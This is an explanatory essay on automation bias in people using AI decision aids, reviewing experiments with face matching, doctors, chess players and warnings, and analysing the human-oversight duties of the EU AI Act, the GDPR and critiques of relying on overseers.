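People who think through a problem before seeing advice may also become harder to correct. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if the doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

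A measure can therefore reduce over-reliance without improving decisions. The figures below are invented and continue the earlier example of a decision-maker with 200 questions. The advice is wrong on 30 questions that she first answered correctly, and right on 50 that she first answered incorrectly.

| Invented example | Right answers given up | Wrong answers kept | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
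| No measure | 12 of 30 | 20 of 50 | 158 |
| Measure A | 6 of 30 | 26 of 50 | 158 |
| Measure B | 6 of 30 | 32 of 50 | 152 |

Both measures halve her over-reliance rate, from 40% to 20%, but measure A does not improve her accuracy and measure B reduces it. Both would look successful in a study that reported only over-reliance.

Such a measure backfires more easily when the system is better. Suppose the advice were wrong in only 5 of the cases where she was right, and right in 55 of the cases where she was wrong. Halving her over-reliance would then give her only one more correct answer, and she would lose it again if her under-reliance rate rose by two percentage points.

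### Matching faces

Kokje and colleagues measured both kinds of error with a real system. People living in Germany looked at pairs of photographs online and decided whether each pair showed the same man. The advice, including its errors, was the actual output of Facenet, a face-recognition network published in 2015. The researchers selected the pairs so that Facenet was right on 92.5% of them.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice straight away on half of the pairs, and on the other half only if they pressed a key. They pressed it 27% of the time. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When Facenet was right, they did slightly worse if they had to ask for its answer. When it was wrong, they seemed to do somewhat better, though this could be due to chance.

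When people did ask for advice, they were more likely to follow it than when it appeared unasked. They probably asked when they were unsure. If so, giving advice only on request reduces over-reliance mainly on the cases people find easy.

Another experiment, with 77 people, always showed Facenet's answer but hid a similarity score for the two faces until people asked for it. Those who asked then agreed with Facenet less often, and were less accurate when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked when they already doubted the answer. People asked on 20% of the pairs that Facenet got wrong and 12% of those it got right, so their doubts had some basis. But Facenet was wrong so rarely that about 88% of the requests were for pairs it had got right.

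The last experiment, with 86 people, tested a form of deciding before seeing advice. On 40 pairs, participants answered alone and then saw Facenet's answer only if it contradicted theirs. On another 40 they saw its answer straight away, and on a further 40 they had no advice. People were more accurate with either method of giving advice than with none. The table compares the two methods as shares of all decisions, with totals calculated from the published figures.

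| | Advice straight away | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, although Facenet was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Wrong after seeing wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Wrong in the same way as Facenet, so no advice appeared | – | 1.92% |
| All wrong answers | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That conclusion fits the first experiment better than the last, in which people who decided first made less use of the wrong advice they saw and missed less of the correct advice. They also finished with the same wrong answer as Facenet more often, in 2.82% of decisions against 2.12%.

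Over-reliance appears to fall only if one leaves out the cases where the person and the system made the same mistake. The interface can't help in those cases, because there is no disagreement to make the person reconsider. On the pairs that Facenet got wrong, 26% of people's first answers were also wrong, and this rose to 38% after they saw Facenet disagree with their correct answers. When the advice was on screen from the start, 28% of answers were wrong. Each person saw only three of these pairs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that deciding first protects people.

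Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk work such as passport control, where some scepticism is useful. They also say that under-reliance matters more when a system is much better than people, as face-matching systems tend to be. Both points apply at a border, where the first favours scepticism and the second favours reliance. It would be more useful to ask whether it is worse for an officer to let an impostor through by wrongly accepting a match or to delay an honest traveller by wrongly rejecting one.

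### A traffic light for doctors

Extra checking would take less effort if people did it only where the advice was likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested a signal meant to help people do this in a randomised trial with 72 doctors, all of whom had some training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

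One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received a two-part "nudge". The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also had a number and a coloured light beside it, based on the confidence levels of three language models from different families for that recommendation.

Under Qazi and colleagues' preregistered plan, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. The doctors read stored recommendations instead of chatting with the model, so differences in prompting could not affect the advice.

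Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, half of which had wrong advice, and the trial's summary doesn't report separate effects for right and wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it made doctors doubt good advice and lowered their scores on those cases by 5 points, the gain on the flawed cases was about 20. The lights could also have reassured doctors about correct recommendations, in which case some of the gain did not come from reducing over-reliance. The trial is good evidence that the nudge helped overall with this mix of cases, but a hospital where ChatGPT errs far less often would need the separate figures to judge whether the nudge would help there.

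Besides prompting doctors to think, the light also gave them a second opinion from other models, which the control group did not have. Doctors in the nudge group saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't show how much the figure would have contributed on its own.

Planted errors may be unusually easy for such a signal to detect. One of the three models in the registered plan, GPT-5.1, also generated the recommendations, and it may detect an error inserted by a researcher more readily than one of its own. If all three models make the same error, the light could turn green on wrong advice. A doctor who treated their agreement as three independent opinions would be showing correlation neglect.

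### Telling people that the system can be wrong

A warning is easier to provide than a traffic light and needs no information about the individual case. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, namely those with one particular 40-to-60 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

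In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the AI. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In the second experiment, 198 people read that AI could reduce human error, and half of them also read that it could be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

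| Message | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |

The general warning significantly reduced errors, by almost half, both while people had the AI and afterwards, when some would otherwise have kept repeating its mistake. The results of the first experiment are less clear. The group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error over accuracy, but the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly.

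The AI's true error rate was about 17%. The uninformed students gave the closest estimate afterwards, 22%, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice most. The "80% correct" group guessed 35%. Simply knowing how often the AI erred therefore can't explain the results. The warnings may have worked by making people look at each sample more carefully from the start.

Errors were no more common with the warning on samples that the AI labelled correctly, so the warning seems to have reduced over-reliance without making people less accurate when the advice was right. But this task could hardly have revealed such a harm, because anyone who compared the colours could find the right answer. People almost never erred on the clearer samples, so there were few mistakes for correct advice to prevent. A warning might well do more harm in radiology, where a reader who becomes suspicious of the software may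 reject a correct mark that she can't confirm.

The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than those without it. Leaving out a biased system therefore protected people better than warning them about it, at least on a task they can do well alone.

### Pointing to the decision instead of making it

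An alert can mark a decision as important without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such alerts with full recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as important, and in the rest the players had no help. The advice was highly accurate, and the researchers planted no errors in it.

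Players made the best immediate decisions when they saw the recommended move, but they made more mistakes and took longer in the moves that followed. Alerts that didn't recommend a move improved the immediate decision less, but players also did better afterwards. Overall, players did better with either kind of help than alone.

Measures of over-reliance leave out this drawback of following correct advice. Poulidis and colleagues believe that a recommended move interrupts players' thinking and reduces their effort, so they are poorly prepared for the next decision. Another possible explanation is that the best move leads to a position the player doesn't understand and would never have reached alone, so she would struggle however hard she had been thinking. Explaining the plan behind the move would help only with the second problem.

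Expert chess players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from an alert alone, while weaker players gained less. An alert can't supply a skill that someone lacks or help on decisions the system fails to mark. People who learn to concentrate only when an alert appears may therefore make more omission errors. The chess experiment provided little evidence about this risk because its tool was so reliable.

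### Instruction and practice with failures

Training may reduce some errors without any change to the interface. In the cockpit study of pairs and solo pilots described earlier, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

The difference makes sense if training mainly teaches people what to do once the system gives advice. A wrong instruction on the screen can remind a student to look at the gauges, but when the system is silent, she has to keep checking them unprompted for the whole flight. A fixed schedule of checks might reduce omission errors more than additional training would, although this study did not test one.

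In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process-control system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced occasional failures of the aid instead of only hearing about them. Verifying each diagnosis required certain information, and the researchers measured complacency by how much of it people looked at.

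People who had experienced failures during training checked significantly more, but still less than they should have. More checking should reduce commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and in this experiment those errors were associated with high complacency. But the experiment had only 24 participants and the failure was rare, so it can't show how many errors the training prevents. Some people who checked too little still did not follow the wrong advice.

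Practice with failures could also make trainees trust the system too little. The forecasters studied by Dietvorst and colleagues abandoned a model that was better than they were after seeing it err. Trainees might do the same if their practice cases contain many failures and few successes. A course could avoid this by showing where the system fails and by including cases where the trainee's own judgement is worse. Feedback helps with this, and it is available in training because someone knows the right answer, even if it is missing at work.

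### Time costs and lasting effects

Deciding before seeing the advice takes about as long as working without the system, so an organisation that bought the system to save time loses much of the saving. Selective display reduces only the time spent reconsidering. In the face-matching experiment, people had to reconsider about 15% of the pairs, but they still had to judge every pair themselves. Reading a warning or glancing at a coloured light takes seconds, but if either works by making people check more, the checks take time too. Training takes hours at the start, and more time whenever it leads to a check. In the chess games, recommended moves saved time immediately, but players lost some of that saving later.

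The time lost to a fixed delay is easy to estimate. A doctor who sees 60 cases a day and waits 30 seconds for the advice on each spends half an hour a day waiting. Suppose that 2% of the advice is wrong, that she would accept 40% of the wrong advice without the delay, and that the delay halves that share. The delay then prevents about one error every four days, or one for every two hours of waiting. This estimate leaves out any good advice that the delay leads her to reject.

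That may be worthwhile for missed cancers but not for spelling mistakes in a letter. If the riskiest tenth of cases contained half of the errors, a delay on those cases alone would prevent half as many errors and take three minutes a day, or 25 minutes per error prevented. This is about a fifth of the time per error that a delay on every case would take, but it would work only if the system or the doctor could pick out the riskiest cases in advance.

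None of these experiments shows that an effect lasts through weeks of ordinary work. Vicente and Matute tested people without the AI, but in the same session as the warning. The registered plan for the doctors' trial was a single session of about 75 minutes. A warning becomes familiar when it appears every morning, and people may soon ignore a red light that is usually a false alarm, as doctors do with drug alerts. Practice with failures might last longer, since people remember being caught out. But a trainee who sees two failures in her first week and then a thousand correct diagnoses has good reason to trust the system more, and she can become complacent again.

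## Accountability and the legal duty of human oversight

Many laws rely on people to correct the errors of automated systems. Lawmakers expect an official who makes the final decision and is accountable for it to stop a bad recommendation before it harms anyone.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that flags claims as possible fraud, and an official must approve each flag before the office stops a payment. She can correct a false flag only if the claimant's file contains some sign of the error and she recognises it. She also needs time to read the file and the authority to overrule the software. And she must be able to overrule it without expecting punishment. She might expect punishment if her managers blame her for every fraud she lets through but excuse colleagues who followed the software.

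A reviewer can correct a false flag only if she has time to examine it, recognises the error and overrules the software, so a weakness at any of these steps limits how many errors she corrects. If she has time to examine half of the false flags, recognises the error in 60% of those and then overrules the software 70% of the time, she corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of the errors. Training that raised her recognition rate from 60% to 90% would bring the total to only 31.5%.

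### Making people answer for their decisions

Psychologists have found that people who expect to justify their judgements to others are less prone to many kinds of bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a summary of two early experiments with students and commercial pilots, notes that nobody had yet established whether this also held for performing a task such as flying.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested the effect of accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights that allowed both omission and commission errors. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

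The finding about felt accountability is a correlation that the researchers found only in a later analysis of the data. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. The result therefore doesn't show that an airline could reduce errors by making its pilots feel more accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students in an experiment published in 2000. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias. What people have to account for therefore seems to matter, since someone who answers only for speed has little reason to check the automation. The students may also have had more room to improve than the pilots, who already answer for their passengers' safety at work, but neither experiment tested that explanation. Wilkins,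 in a thesis at Arizona State University, found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

The pilots were also likely to "remember" signs of a problem that had never appeared. An overseer may therefore be sincere but wrong when she tells an investigator that she checked the other evidence, so her statement is weak proof that the oversight worked.

Accountability can also make people follow advice they doubt. Judges in Kentucky may have granted more lenient bail partly because a recommendation protected them from blame. An office can create the same pressure by accident if it asks for a written reason only when staff overrule the software. If each reason takes ten minutes to write, an official who doubts eight flags a day would spend 80 minutes overruling them but almost no time approving them. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions instead would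 remove most of that difference.

### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in education and employment. Under the current text, published on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, the provider (usually the developer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

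Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This is a modest demand, since an overseer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. A general warning reduced errors in one experiment, but a reminder did not stop the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong advice, and it doesn't mention under-reliance.

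*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. It also criticises the law for placing the duty mainly on providers, although automation bias depends on both the system's design and the setting in which people work. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer, such as a hospital or bank using the system, decides how many cases each person handles in an hour. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

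For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than having two people monitor a shared display, as Skitka's pairs of students did, although a close resemblance can still mislead both people. EU countries can drop the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply to the kind of police work that led to the wrongful arrests in the United States.

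None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as education and employment.
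- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. It also softens a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

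### When human involvement is meaningful

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented.

If the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR is read literally, a bank could escape the rule by paying someone to approve every rejection the software recommends, and the applicant would lose her protection against automated decisions. Official guidance therefore asks for human involvement that is meaningful, not just token. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making*, written during a British debate about removing Article 22, argues that the article should also cover officials who rubber-stamp a score because of automation bias.

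In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, cites this judgment and an earlier one on airline passenger data as establishing a link between fairness and human intervention.

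How much people rely on a score can therefore affect which legal rules apply, but this reliance is hard to determine from an organisation's records. For example, an agreement rate can't distinguish between two loan officers who each agree with the software in 98% of cases, if one reads every file and finds that the software is usually right and the other never opens a file. A regulator would learn more by checking whether the officers had time to read the files and what they did when the software was wrong.

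### The case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that the policies share two flaws. First, they assume that people can provide this oversight, though the evidence suggests that people often can't. Second, as a result, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

Green argues that the promise of human oversight can create a false sense of security. A legislature might accept an error-prone risk score that it would otherwise reject for deciding who goes to jail, because it is assured that a judge will catch the errors. If judges can't catch them, the assurance has made the harm more likely. Green adds that the promise of oversight lets agencies and software vendors escape accountability, because they can blame the person who made the final decision. That person may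 have had neither the information nor the time to decide differently.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had distorted it, so it is too strong to say that people in general can't oversee algorithms. But Green's argument about false security still applies whenever a government treats oversight as a safeguard without checking that it works in that office, with that system.

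Green proposes to put the burden of justification on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain why it suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. An agency that wants the algorithm has a reason to present the evidence favourably, so the review's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the reviewers had the expertise and data to challenge that evidence.

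Defenders of oversight reply that it can be improved, and Green accepts that this is possible. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points out that people have taken over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations and that millions of users have spotted errors by ChatGPT. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of experience with it. It proposes compulsory tests of human oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief, similarly argues that organisations should use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular case.

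These proposals are closer to Green's than the debate suggests, since he also wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. The main difference is that Green would also require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, even if its overseers passed every test.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

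The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. To simulate work, the applicants did sums for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. In 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professional's pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done, or how much that applicant had paid back.

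About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others received advice from a random forest, an older kind of model that combines many decision trees. A "generic" version used the applicants' gender and nationality along with details such as age and education. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality. The researchers planted no errors. In their tests the generic version was right about 92% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, though they warn that these figures may be too high because they had no separate test data.

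| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

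That conclusion is sound, but the professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when its advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call their behaviour algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

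Even weak reliance on AI advice can change who gets the job. Suppose that, without advice, employers choose the woman in 52% of close decisions between a man and a woman. Advice that always favours the man and shifts their choices by only five points would lower this to 47%, reversing the bias. Most individual decisions would stay the same, but the advice has a large effect on the overall pattern because it always favours the same side.

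The experiment also shows a limit of the usual measures of reliance. Using gender and nationality seems to have made the generic AI's predictions more accurate, so a professional who followed it and picked the better performer would count as relying on it appropriately, even though her choice could violate anti-discrimination law. An overseer who is good at spotting wrong predictions may therefore still fail to stop unfair ones.

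The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. This warning gave them something like the knowledge of a system's limits that Article 14 requires, but it did not prevent the discrimination. However, the professionals earned money for picking high performers and nothing for being fair, so the experiment can't show what people would do if their job were to prevent discrimination.

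Real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the study, recommends providing such guidance, giving overseers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together. These recommendations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. They come from the interviews and from workshops with experts and policymakers.

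### Testing the person and the system together

Regulators are used to testing products, but whether human oversight works also depends on the overseer, including her training and workload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess human oversight. The problem extends beyond the EU, because several other countries, including Argentina, Uganda and South Africa, already have rules on human involvement, though less specific than the EU's.

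A test would have to count the good advice that overseers reject as well as the errors they catch. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An overseer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but also overturns 30 right answers, leaving 60 wrong decisions. She has caught 40% of the errors and made the results worse. If all errors are equally harmful, oversight improves accuracy only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

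where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors she catches and f is the share of right answers she overturns. With e at 5% and c at 40%, she can overturn at most 2.1% of right answers before she does more harm than good. If the system improves and e falls to 1%, the limit is 0.4%.

Such a test also needs many errors. An overseer who catches 10 of 20 errors might have a true detection rate from 27% to 73%. If the overseer catches 100 of 200, the range narrows to 43% to 57%, but a system that is wrong 2% of the time would need about 10,000 cases to produce 200 errors. Testers could plant errors to save time. An office could spread these errors thinly over months of normal work to keep overseers from becoming unusually alert, provided that someone removes each one before it affects a claimant.
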